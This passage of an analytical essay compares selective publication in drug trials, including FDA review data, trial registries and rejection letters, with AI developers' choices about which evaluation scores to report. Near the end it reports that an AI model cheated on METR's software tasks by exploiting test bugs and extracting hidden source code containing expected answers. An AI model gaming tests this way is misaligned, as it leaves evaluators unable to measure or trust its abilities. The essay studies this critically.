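| Antipsychotics for schizophrenia | FDA reviews | 24 | 67% | 17% | 0 of 8 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Antidepressants for anxiety disorders | FDA reviews | 57 | 72% | 14% | 3 of 16 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
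| All new drugs approved in 2001 and 2002 | FDA reviews | 164 | 76% | 22% | Not comparable | Not calculated | Not calculated |
| Psychotherapy for depression | Public research grants | 55 | Not known | 24% | Not known | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The anxiety figures come from Roest, de Jonge and colleagues (2015), whose data included trials in panic disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. According to Psychiatric News' *Reporting Bias Found in Trials of Antidepressants for Anxiety Disorders*, the FDA judged 41 of the 57 trials positive. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Review identifies reporting bias in anxiety disorder trials* reports that 40 of these 41 were published in journals, compared with nine of the 16 negative trials. The articles on six of those nine showed outcome reporting bias or spin, which leaves three negative trials reported without either. This count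 uses a stricter standard than the one for the older antidepressants, because it also excludes articles with a misleading abstract.

The studies also differ in what they count as published. Rising and colleagues made the broadest comparison, covering 164 trials from 33 successful applications for drugs with new active ingredients. They also counted a trial as published if an article pooling several trials reported its results separately, and 26 trials qualified only in this way. If they had required a stand-alone article, as Turner's group usually did, about 38% of the trials would have been unpublished instead of 22%. The antipsychotic study also accepted one article that covered three trials.

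Rising's group could not calculate an average effect size because the drugs treated many different illnesses, but they found the same bias towards favourable results. The odds of publication were 4.7 times as high for trials with a favourable primary outcome, after allowing for whether the trial compared the drug with another active treatment. For the published trials, the FDA's reviews contained 43 primary outcomes that did not favour the new drug, and the journal articles left out 20 of them.

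They also compared the FDA's conclusion with the article's for 99 trials in which both gave one. Nine conclusions changed, all in the drug's favour. Only ten of the FDA's conclusions did not already favour the drug, so nine of those ten became more favourable in the journal.

### Bias without industry funding

*Is there an excess of significant findings in published studies of psychotherapy* points out that the commercial motive for hiding failed trials would not seem to apply to psychotherapy. If industry funding were the only cause of selective publication, publicly funded psychotherapy trials should show little of it.

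*Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment* covers trials funded by US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants awarded between 1972 and 2008. Of these trials, 24% (95% confidence interval 13% to 37%) were unpublished, compared with 31% (21% to 43%) of the companies' antidepressant trials. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then asked the investigators of the 13 unpublished trials for their results and obtained data from 11. In trials that compared psychotherapy with a control group, the average effect size was 0.52 in the published trials, 0.20 in the unpublished ones, and 0.39 in both combined. Leaving out the unpublished trials had therefore raised the apparent benefit by 0.13, about twice the increase found for the older antidepressants. However, this calculation included only six unpublished trials, and the difference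 between published and unpublished trials was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.07).

The combined effect size of 0.39 does not show that psychotherapy works better than antidepressants, because the control group in some of the trials received no treatment. That makes a therapy look better than a comparison with placebo would. In trials whose control group received some treatment, including usual care or a placebo, the combined effect size was 0.26.

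Journals had rejected reports of two of the 13 unpublished trials, and investigators had never submitted six others, though they still hoped to submit three of those. It was unclear whether anyone had tried to publish the remaining five. Some investigators thought their findings weren't interesting enough to publish, while others had been distracted by other work or had practical problems. The researchers doubted that the investigators were trying to suppress weak results, since most academics would gain more from an extra publication than they would lose from a null finding.

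Evidence of publication bias in other trials without industry funding is mixed. *When psychiatry does not learn* (Cobbaert, Elwyn and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which all ten NIH grants for psychotherapy trials in adults with obsessive-compulsive disorder had led to publications. If each trial had a 24% chance of going unpublished, all ten would still be published about 7% of the time, so this result doesn't establish that the field is free of publication bias. The same essay cites a study of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder trials funded by a nonprofit organisation, in which publication differed by outcome.

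Study publication bias can therefore occur without a commercial sponsor. The psychotherapy study could not test whether academics switch outcomes or analyses as often as companies do, so industry funding could still make outcome reporting bias worse. The researchers asked the NIH for the original grant documents, but it had kept only a handful of the protocols from before 2000. Without the missing protocols, they could not check whether an article's main outcome was the one the investigators had planned, so the true effect of psychotherapy may be lower than 0.39.

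### Whether stronger drugs leave less to hide

*Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* found that journals inflated the effect size of antipsychotics by only 8%, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.54). Turner, who also led this study, and his co-authors attributed the small inflation to the drugs' larger benefit. A more effective drug succeeds in a larger share of its trials, so its company has fewer failures to leave out. With 75 patients per group, a drug with the antipsychotics' average effect size of 0.44 should succeed in about three-quarters of its trials, well above the rate for the older antidepressants. The antipsychotics averaged three trials each, while the older antidepressants averaged about six.

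The results support this explanation and don't suggest that the makers of antipsychotics reported their failures more honestly. Of the eight trials that the FDA did not judge positive, three went unpublished, and articles presented the other five as positive. A journal reader would therefore have counted 21 trials, all positive, while the FDA had 24 trials, 16 of them positive. One risperidone trial also appeared as two articles, one on its Canadian sites and one on its American sites.

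The article on one quetiapine trial made a doubtful result look better. The primary analysis gave a P value of 0.07, and the FDA's medical reviewer thought the trial provided only "marginal support" for the drug. Among patients who completed the trial, the FDA's statistician found no difference at all between quetiapine and placebo. The article's abstract began with significant differences seen in earlier weeks. The results section reported the P value of 0.07 as "marginally significant" but left out the analysis of patients who completed the trial.

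The weaker antipsychotics also had more unsuccessful trials to hide than the stronger ones. Iloperidone (0.28) and ziprasidone (0.30) had the smallest effect sizes of the eight drugs in the FDA data and accounted for five of the eight unsuccessful trials. Ziprasidone's effect size was inflated the most, by 20%.

The anxiety trials show that a drug's strength is only part of the explanation. Their average effect size was 0.33, almost the same as for the older antidepressants in depression, yet 72% of them succeeded. Trials with about 120 patients per group would succeed that often with an effect of this size, so larger trials might explain the higher success rate. Journals inflated the effect size by 15%, less than half as much as for the older antidepressants in depression, and the difference was not significant (P = 0.18). A company with a modestly effective drug may therefore have fewer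 failed trials to hide if it runs larger ones.

For antipsychotics, the effect size against placebo also doesn't reflect everything companies left out. Ziprasidone's Trial 115, with more than 400 patients, was the only positive trial that went unpublished. Every dose beat placebo, so the FDA eventually counted the trial as a success. But haloperidol, a much older drug, did significantly better than ziprasidone on four of five measures. The FDA's statistician noted that the trial's secondary objective was originally to compare the two drugs, but became a comparison of haloperidol with placebo after the trial ended.

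Iloperidone did significantly worse than an established drug in all four of its trials, according to the FDA's review. Neither of the two articles on these trials reported this. Doctors usually have to choose between several antipsychotics, so these results probably mattered more to them than a slightly inflated advantage over placebo.

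## Rules that put trial results and FDA decisions on the public record

Turner's group could list the older antidepressant trials only because the FDA had kept files on them. Rules introduced since 2000 have made some of the same information public. A registry entry now often shows that a trial exists, what its sponsor planned to measure and, if the sponsor has obeyed the law, the results. Since 2025, the FDA has also published many of its letters refusing to approve drugs.

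### Registering trials before they start

A 1997 law required the US National Institutes of Health to set up a public list of trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. The NIH opened the list, ClinicalTrials.gov, in February 2000. It was mainly meant to help patients find trials they could join, so each entry gave the trial's purpose, enrolment criteria and locations. Sponsors did not have to report results.

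The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Lancet*, announced a stricter rule in September 2004, the month after GSK settled the New York lawsuit over paroxetine. Its members would consider a trial for publication only if the sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule took effect in July 2005, with a short grace period for trials already under way. A company can't know in advance which of its trials will succeed, so it had to register them all to be able to publish the successes in a leading journal. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73%, to about 22,700.

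The editors could not make a company submit an article, so a registered trial could still go unpublished, but outsiders could use the registry to count the missing trials without the FDA's files. Each entry also names the primary outcome, and the registry keeps earlier versions, so a reader can see whether the sponsor changed the outcome. That helps only if the sponsor registered on time and defined the outcome specifically. If the outcome is listed only as "change in depression", the sponsor can choose the scale and the week of measurement afterwards.

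### Posting results by law

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 extended mandatory registration to a much wider range of trials and added a requirement to post results. It covers most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices beyond the earliest phase. The FDA (2024) explained in a letter to campaigners that sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Results are generally due a year after the primary completion date, when investigators finish collecting data on the primary outcome. *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (Gottfried, 2026) describes the results as tables showing how many patients entered and left the trial, their characteristics at the start, the primary and secondary outcomes, and adverse events.

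Until a regulation took effect on 18 January 2017, companies did not have to post trial results for drugs that were never approved. The regulation requires them to post these results, except for trials that had already finished by that date. It also requires sponsors to post the protocol and statistical analysis plan with the results. With those documents, a reader of the pooled desvenlafaxine article could have checked the planned analysis without the FDA review.

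The Act still doesn't cover phase 1 drug trials, observational studies or trials of purely behavioural treatments, such as a typical trial of psychotherapy for depression. A grant may require investigators to post results anyway, but the FDA can't enforce the terms of a grant. The Act also doesn't apply to trials that ended before it passed, including all 74 in Turner's first comparison.

Posted results also contain much less information than an FDA review. They give the sponsor's own analysis, without the agency's verdict or a statistician's reanalysis of the data. The FDA told the campaigners that it is generally impossible to draw conclusions about a product's safety or efficacy from a trial's registry entry alone. That is a fair warning about a single trial, but an entry is often enough to check whether a trial happened and whether its main result matches the journal article.

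### Accepting a study before its results exist

Unlike the registry and the Act, Registered Reports change what journals choose to print. The journal *Cortex* introduced them in 2013. Authors submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data, so referees can ask for changes while the design can still be improved. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the result, provided the authors follow it. They can add unplanned analyses if they label them as such. Authors then gain nothing by switching outcomes, because the article is already accepted.

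Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary articles, close to the 94% of published antidepressant trials that appeared positive. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt, including attempts to repeat earlier findings, and this may explain some of the gap. But a great many of the hypotheses would have to be doubtful to explain a difference of 52 percentage points.

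Registered Reports are voluntary and remain rare for drug trials. A company already has to settle its protocol with the FDA and may not want to wait for referees as well. The format also doesn't help with a study that no one proposes to a journal.

### Rules or scandals

Turner's 2022 update found that the makers of newer antidepressants published more of their unsuccessful trials than the makers of older ones had. The increase followed the new rules, but it also followed the lawsuits and bad publicity over paroxetine, and either could have caused it.

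Some of the evidence for the rules comes from Zou and colleagues (2018), who compared trials from before and after the Act. They examined 142 trials behind 37 psychiatric and neurological drugs that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2014. All 41 trials subject to the Act had a registry entry and posted results. Of the 101 earlier trials, 64% had an entry and 10% had posted results. Positive trials were more likely than others to be published in a journal, but only in the earlier group. The Act may have contributed to this change by requiring a company that delays posting results while it seeks a drug's first approval to post them within 30 days of getting it. A company gains much less by keeping a failed trial out of the journals if the results will appear in the registry anyway.

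Publicly funded trials help test the rival explanation, lawsuits against drug companies, because those lawsuits should hardly affect them. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials funded by the US heart institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, when investigators had to register their primary outcome publicly in advance, only two (8%) did. Registration may well have caused the drop, but standard treatment for heart disease had also improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an advantage.

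Companies began disclosing trial results before the law required it. Lilly was posting results on its website in 2004, and GSK agreed to a public register that year as part of its settlement, while the Act's duty to post results began only in 2008. Companies have also complied better than universities, though both are subject to the same law. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that 64% of 4,209 trials with results due had reported them, and that trials with industry sponsors were more likely to have done so on time. Companies might comply more because they fear lawsuits, or because they employ people to deal with regulators, which a hospital doctor running one trial does not.

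The two explanations are hard to separate because the scandals helped produce the rules. The heart trials and the before-and-after comparison make it likely that registration has an effect of its own. For antidepressants, nearly all the improvement came from two drugs, which is too little evidence to tell how much of it each explanation accounts for.

### Missing results and uncollected fines

In April 2026, the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the Act had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA cracks down on sponsor and researchers failure to publish trial data* reports that the analysis covered trials past their deadline and excluded phase 1 and small device studies. On 30 March, the agency had messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials.

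In 2024 the FDA said that no algorithm could reliably identify the trials the Act covers, and that its staff had to check non-public documents by hand. Some of the 29.6% may therefore be exempt or have a valid reason for delay. The FDA also said in its announcement that companies and researchers often fail to disclose negative results, and other research supports that, but this analysis only counted missing results and can't show whether they were negative.

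The finding appears to conflict with what the agency wrote to the campaigners two years earlier, that more than 430 inspections since 2017 had found a high degree of compliance. Inspectors may have mostly visited organisations that were used to regulators, whereas the 2026 analysis searched the whole registry. The FDA said that fewer than 5% of its earlier warnings about missing results had come from inspections and complaints.

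The March messages were only reminders. The formal process begins with a preliminary notice, which gives the sponsor 30 days to act. If the FDA then finds a violation, it publishes a Notice of Noncompliance and allows another 30 days. After that, it can seek a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each further day, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020). A sponsor that remained in violation for a year after the second deadline could owe about $3.7 million, before adjusting for inflation. The agency can also ask a court for an injunction or pursue criminal charges.

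The FDA had issued five Notices of Noncompliance by December 2023 and said that the sponsors had resolved all five cases. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices and penalties listed eight notices and recorded no fines. The most recent dated notice went to Mezzion Pharma in January 2026. On 25 November, Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*, reported two more, sent to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma in October. Ten notices is very few compared with the more than 3,000 trials that appear to be missing results.

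The campaigners, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, had asked the FDA to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year and to start fining those who ignored them. The agency refused both requests. It said preliminary notices were already very effective, while imposing a fine requires gathering evidence and witnesses for a hearing before an administrative judge, followed by possible appeals. This would take staff time away from inspection reports that might reveal a danger to patients.

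This is a reasonable argument against fining every noncompliant sponsor, but it is weak support for issuing no fines at all, since a few might have persuaded many other sponsors to comply. The reminders were a cheap alternative, but the FDA did not send them on this scale until 2026. The campaign group TranspariMED thought that most of the institutions had never before heard from the agency about this duty.

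### Rejection letters and company announcements

When the FDA can't approve an application in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. The company may fix the problems and apply again. For most of the letters' history, the FDA kept them confidential unless it later approved the drug, so investors and patients had to rely on what the company chose to announce.

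Peter Lurie, then a senior FDA official, and his colleagues compared the letters with the press releases in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (*BMJ*, 2015). They used the same basic method as Turner, with press releases in place of journal articles. They took 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013, broke each letter and press release into separate statements, sorted the statements by subject and looked for matches.

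| Content of the FDA's letters | Number | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for not approving the drug | 687 statements | 93 (14%) |
| Request for a new trial of safety or efficacy | 32 letters | 19 (59%) |
| Higher death rate among treated patients | 7 letters | 1 (14%) |

Companies issued no press release about 11 of the 61 rejection letters, and press releases about another 13 matched none of the FDA's statements. The public therefore learned none of the agency's reasons from a press release in 24 cases (39%).

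The 14% figure makes companies look worse than they were. The letters averaged 11 reasons each, some of them minor, and nobody would expect a press release to repeat them all. The omissions in the other two rows are harder to excuse, because a request for a new trial can delay a drug by years and a higher death rate matters to anyone who took the drug in a trial. FDA employees did the matching on their own agency's letters, and outsiders could not repeat it because the letters were confidential.

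An FDA task force proposed publishing the letters in 2010, but the agency did not act on the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, also favoured publication but then decided against it. He later said the obstacle was the staff needed to black out confidential passages, not industry's objections, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, an October 2026 column by the head of an advocacy group.

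In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters for applications from 2020 to 2024 that it had since approved. Some of these were already in the review files of individual drugs, so the release mainly made them easier to search. On 4 September, the agency added 89 letters on pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new ones promptly (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA to publish CRLs 'promptly' as drugs are rejected*). The September release was the larger change because it covered drugs that might never reach the market. The archive now goes back to at least 2002, when the agency turned down the antidepressant gepirone, which it approved in 2023.

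The letters partly fill a gap in Turner's data, which covered only approved drugs. They can't replace the reviews, because a letter explains the problems with an application but doesn't have to list every trial or give its results.

### The dispute over confidentiality

Under an FDA regulation, the agency will not reveal that an application exists before approving it, unless its existence is already public. This rule posed little difficulty for releasing the July 2025 letters, because the FDA had approved the drugs, but it did pose difficulty for the September letters. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said that publishing certain letters is "just not legal", according to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*.

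This objection affects few letters, since the FDA says that companies or others already disclose about 96% of filings for novel drugs and biological products (Studna, 2026, *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development*). But the regulation also restricts what the agency can release from a publicly known application, and the law protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A letter that explains what was wrong with a trial may show a competitor how to design a better one.

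On 20 April 2026, the law firm Covington & Burling filed a citizen petition (a formal request to the FDA) on behalf of a drug company it did not name. The firm argued that the FDA had left sensitive details in several letters, including one to Immedica Pharma that had allegedly "provided a roadmap to competitors". It asked the FDA to notify companies of what it planned to reveal so that they could contest it. Capricor, whose treatment for a muscle-wasting disease the FDA had turned down, complained that it had received no warning and that the FDA had misinterpreted its efficacy data.

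Jungman said officials had earlier considered letting companies review the deletions but lacked the staff to do so. The agency began publishing without that review, which saved time but made mistakes more likely. An employee who releases confidential information could face criminal charges.

The FDA stopped posting new letters in April. A government spokesperson confirmed the pause in July and said the agency was evaluating the process, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. Days later, on 10 July, the FDA posted 14 more letters, the oldest dating from 23 April. It didn't explain why it had stopped or resumed. The petition is an obvious possible cause, but Makary, the policy's main champion, also left the agency in May.

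Makary had asked Congress in April for explicit authority to release the letters' contents. The FDA also planned to propose a rule in October 2026 that would expand the commissioner's discretion and end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. Peter Dickos, a lawyer who had warned of lawsuits, told BioSpace that the request to Congress sounded like an admission of legal weakness. He added that a rule only about an application's existence might not settle the dispute over the letters' contents.

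FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), published on 2 October, presented the release of complete response letters as standing practice. It also set out plans for further openness, including the publication of clinical study reports for approved drugs, the kind of document that let outsiders re-examine reboxetine and Study 329. The release of the letters was in doubt again by 12 November, when Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency seemed to have stopped publishing them.

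### Whether announcements became more accurate

Analysts who follow drug companies think publishing the FDA's rejection letters has made the companies franker. Ritu Baral of the investment bank TD Cowen described a company that, before the policy, kept telling investors it needed more clarity about why the FDA had rejected its drug. When she obtained the letter and the minutes of a meeting, the agency's position was clear and consistent in both. A company that did this now would risk being promptly contradicted by the published letter. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reports that Disc Medicine published its own letter when it announced a rejection in February 2026.

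Baral said her view was a personal impression and that she had seen no formal quantitative analysis. Companies may have another reason to be careful, because in August 2026 the FDA agreed to share non-public information with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what listed companies tell investors.

Researchers could now test the analysts' impression by repeating Lurie's comparison with the published letters, and outsiders could check how company statements were matched to them. The fairest measure would be the share of requests for new trials that companies announce, which was 59% before the policy, because almost any investor or patient would want to know about those requests. Researchers would have to count only what a company said before the FDA posted its letter, and redactions would hide some of the agency's reasons. A long pause in publication would leave them fewer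 letters to study, but would also let them see whether companies disclosed less once they stopped expecting the FDA to publish.

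## Where AI developers can choose which evaluation results to publish

Companies that develop AI models, like drug companies, test their own products and decide which results to publish. Developers usually release a model with a system card, which reports how the model did on tests of its abilities and safety. Many of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Outsiders have no full list of the tests a developer ran, so they can't check system cards the way Turner's group checked journal articles.

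### How a developer arrives at a score

Near the end of development, a developer typically has several versions of a model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) write in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that these versions tend to do better on different tasks but perform similarly overall. For each version, the developer chooses a prompt (the instructions the model receives) and a harness (the software, tools and settings through which the model takes the test). The developer also decides how long the model may reason, how many attempts it gets and what counts as success. Five versions, three prompts, two harnesses and two limits on attempts give 60 possible scores on one benchmark, and the system card may report only one.

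*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it began rolling out in September 2026, discloses several choices about which results to report. Each score is the model's highest at any level of reasoning effort. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. On a test of writing attacks on recently discovered software flaws, the results table gives Astra 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.5%. According to a footnote, a limit on the number of turns had held Sol back, and it scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

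Choices like these can be legitimate. A programmer who can run a model four times and keep the solution that works may care most about the four-attempt score. But a developer can see several scores before deciding which to put in the table.

### Counterparts of the distortions in drug trials

Each way of distorting the record of antidepressant trials has a counterpart in AI evaluation.

| Antidepressant trials | AI evaluations |
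|---|---|
| The company leaves a failed trial unpublished | The developer runs a test and doesn't report it |
| The article switches the primary outcome or the analysis | The developer changes the metric, harness, number of attempts or scoring rule after seeing results |
| A pooled article obscures the failure of single trials | An average over several tests obscures a poor result on one |
| The abstract says the drug works when the main result was not significant | The summary describes a mixed result in favourable terms |

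Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in four categories and 60% in a fifth. Its average refusal rate is 91%, which sounds acceptable unless the fifth category is about weapons. Developers can also word results favourably. OpenAI's announcement calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but in its own table a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, scores higher on a general intelligence index (65.7 to 61.2).

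Outcome switching is harder to prove in AI than in drug trials because AI evaluations usually have no public plan to compare the report with. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database of about 102,000 published AI results on 635 benchmarks. The field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for every benchmark, though the database could have missed plans that evaluators filed elsewhere.

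A drug company always wants its drug's benefit to look large, but whether an AI developer wants a high score depends on the test. High scores in mathematics or coding attract customers, while a high score on a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay the release. A high score on a cybersecurity test can have both effects. OpenAI advertised Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It also classified the model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk and released a version that refuses the more advanced requests.

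Reporting a model's highest score at any effort setting can make the model look better at mathematics. The same rule is the right, cautious choice for a test of dangerous capability, since a malicious user would also look for the best settings.

A developer who wanted a low score could test the model only with its safeguards on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) warns that this can make a model appear less dangerous than it would be if users bypassed them. Careless prompting would also lower the score, and a reader couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the testers failed to bring it out.

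The question format can also affect whether a report shows a difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the system card for OpenAI's o3. OpenAI tested o3 and the earlier o1 on solving problems in virology experiments, asking them to pick one correct answer to each question. Both scored 59%, so o3 seemed no more capable. But in a harder format, which requires finding all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of the system card would have missed this increase. The test's creators recommended the harder format only after OpenAI's report appeared, so there is no sign that OpenAI chose the easier one to hide the increase.

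### Reporting the best of many versions

A developer can inflate a score by testing many versions of a model and reporting the best result, even if the test itself stays the same. Suppose the versions are equally good, and each score is the true ability plus an independent random error. A single score is right on average, but the highest of several is too high on average because it is the one with the most favorable error.

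If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average inflation for n versions is s multiplied by

n × ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. The highest error equals z when one version has that error and the other n − 1 have smaller ones, and any of the n versions could have the highest error. The inflation is about 0.56s for two versions, 1.5s for ten and 2.0s for 27.

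If every version of a model has a true success rate of 70%, the versions' scores on a 200-task benchmark would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points. The highest of ten scores would be about 75% on average, and the highest of 27 about 76.5%. On new tasks, the version with the highest score would average about 70%. If the benchmark measured a dangerous ability and the developer reported the lowest of the ten scores, that score would be about 65% on average.

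Real inflation is often smaller, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same tasks. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation is half as large as it would be if their errors were independent. Versions may also differ in quality, in which case part of the higher score is a real improvement, provided the developer releases the version that got that score.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

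Singh and colleagues studied this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The operator, LMArena, converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Some developers tested several versions of a model there before releasing it and could choose to publish only the best result.

Singh's group collected a sample of the anonymous contests from January to March 2025 and identified the developers behind the private models. They counted 10 from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard, for a total of 43. The researchers couldn't see the private models' final scores, so they couldn't measure how much Meta had gained from choosing which scores to publish.

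In their own experiment, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model to the leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the difference between the identical copies' scores was ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, but a developer who reports only the best score still benefits from the noise.

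LMArena had a better case against the paper's simulation. Singh's group reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 points from testing 20. These figures can't both come from the same simulation, since testing more versions always raises the expected best score. LMArena pointed out that the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily. In its own analysis, LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

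By the formula above, a gain of 11 points from 50 versions implies an s of about 5 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies about 27. The intervals for the identical copies extended roughly 21 points either side, which suggests a random error of about 11 points if they are 95% intervals. Most of the simulated spread would then have to come from real differences between versions. LMArena's estimate seems closer to what chance alone could produce once a model has a few thousand votes, but a gain of 11 points can still be enough to pass a competitor.

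Unlike on a fixed benchmark, the inflation on the leaderboard also fades after release, because people keep voting and the new votes don't depend on the earlier choice. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. It denied favouring large companies, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. Singh's group found no private models from academic labs and suspected that only some developers knew they could test privately.

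Private testing also gives developers more user questions, which they can use for training. In an experiment by Singh's group, raising the share of leaderboard data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that the result is weak evidence about leaderboard scores because it came from a separate test of 500 questions with an AI judge.

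According to Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, the company's choices with Llama 4 went beyond the leaderboard. The Decoder quotes him as telling the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If he is right, no single model produced all the published scores. LeCun was openly critical of Meta's AI work by then, so his account warrants some caution.

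### One model with two harnesses

Even when a developer tests only one model, the harness can change its score greatly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it is scored on how efficiently it plays compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best result was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

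The standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions to fit in the model's memory.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
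| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

There is a reasonable case for either harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. It argued that tests should use them because OpenAI's products do. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms, and the adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's tools. It publishes both scores with labels.

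Both organisations disclosed the harness, so the two scores show how much a reporting choice can change a result and are not evidence of concealment. The comparison with the older model was less clear. OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. A footnote says that Astra used OpenAI's harness but not that Sol used a different one. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the 99.9% and 7.8% spread widely without an explanation of the harnesses, including in TNW's own launch coverage.

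### Three ways to count cheating

The scoring rule can matter even more than the harness. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model succeeds at in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

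| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Analysts of drug trials face a similar choice when they decide whether to count dropouts as failures or leave them out. METR's standard rule predates this result, so it works like an analysis specified in a trial protocol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. A developer would prefer the higher estimate if it were trying to impress customers and the lower one if it were trying to reassure regulators.

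METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them robust. Counting the attempts as failures may understate what the model could do if it tried to solve the task honestly, and counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

METR's post also shows that a developer can have a say over what outsiders publish. Because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions. It added that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

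### What system cards leave out

McCaslin and colleagues proposed the STREAM standard, which has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological danger. The criteria cover the exact model version, the safeguards in place, how the testers drew out the model's abilities and the number of runs. They also cover what results would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer set this out in advance. STREAM assesses how well a developer describes its tests, not how good the tests are.

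Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers had prompted and equipped the model, or a specific result that would have overturned its conclusion.

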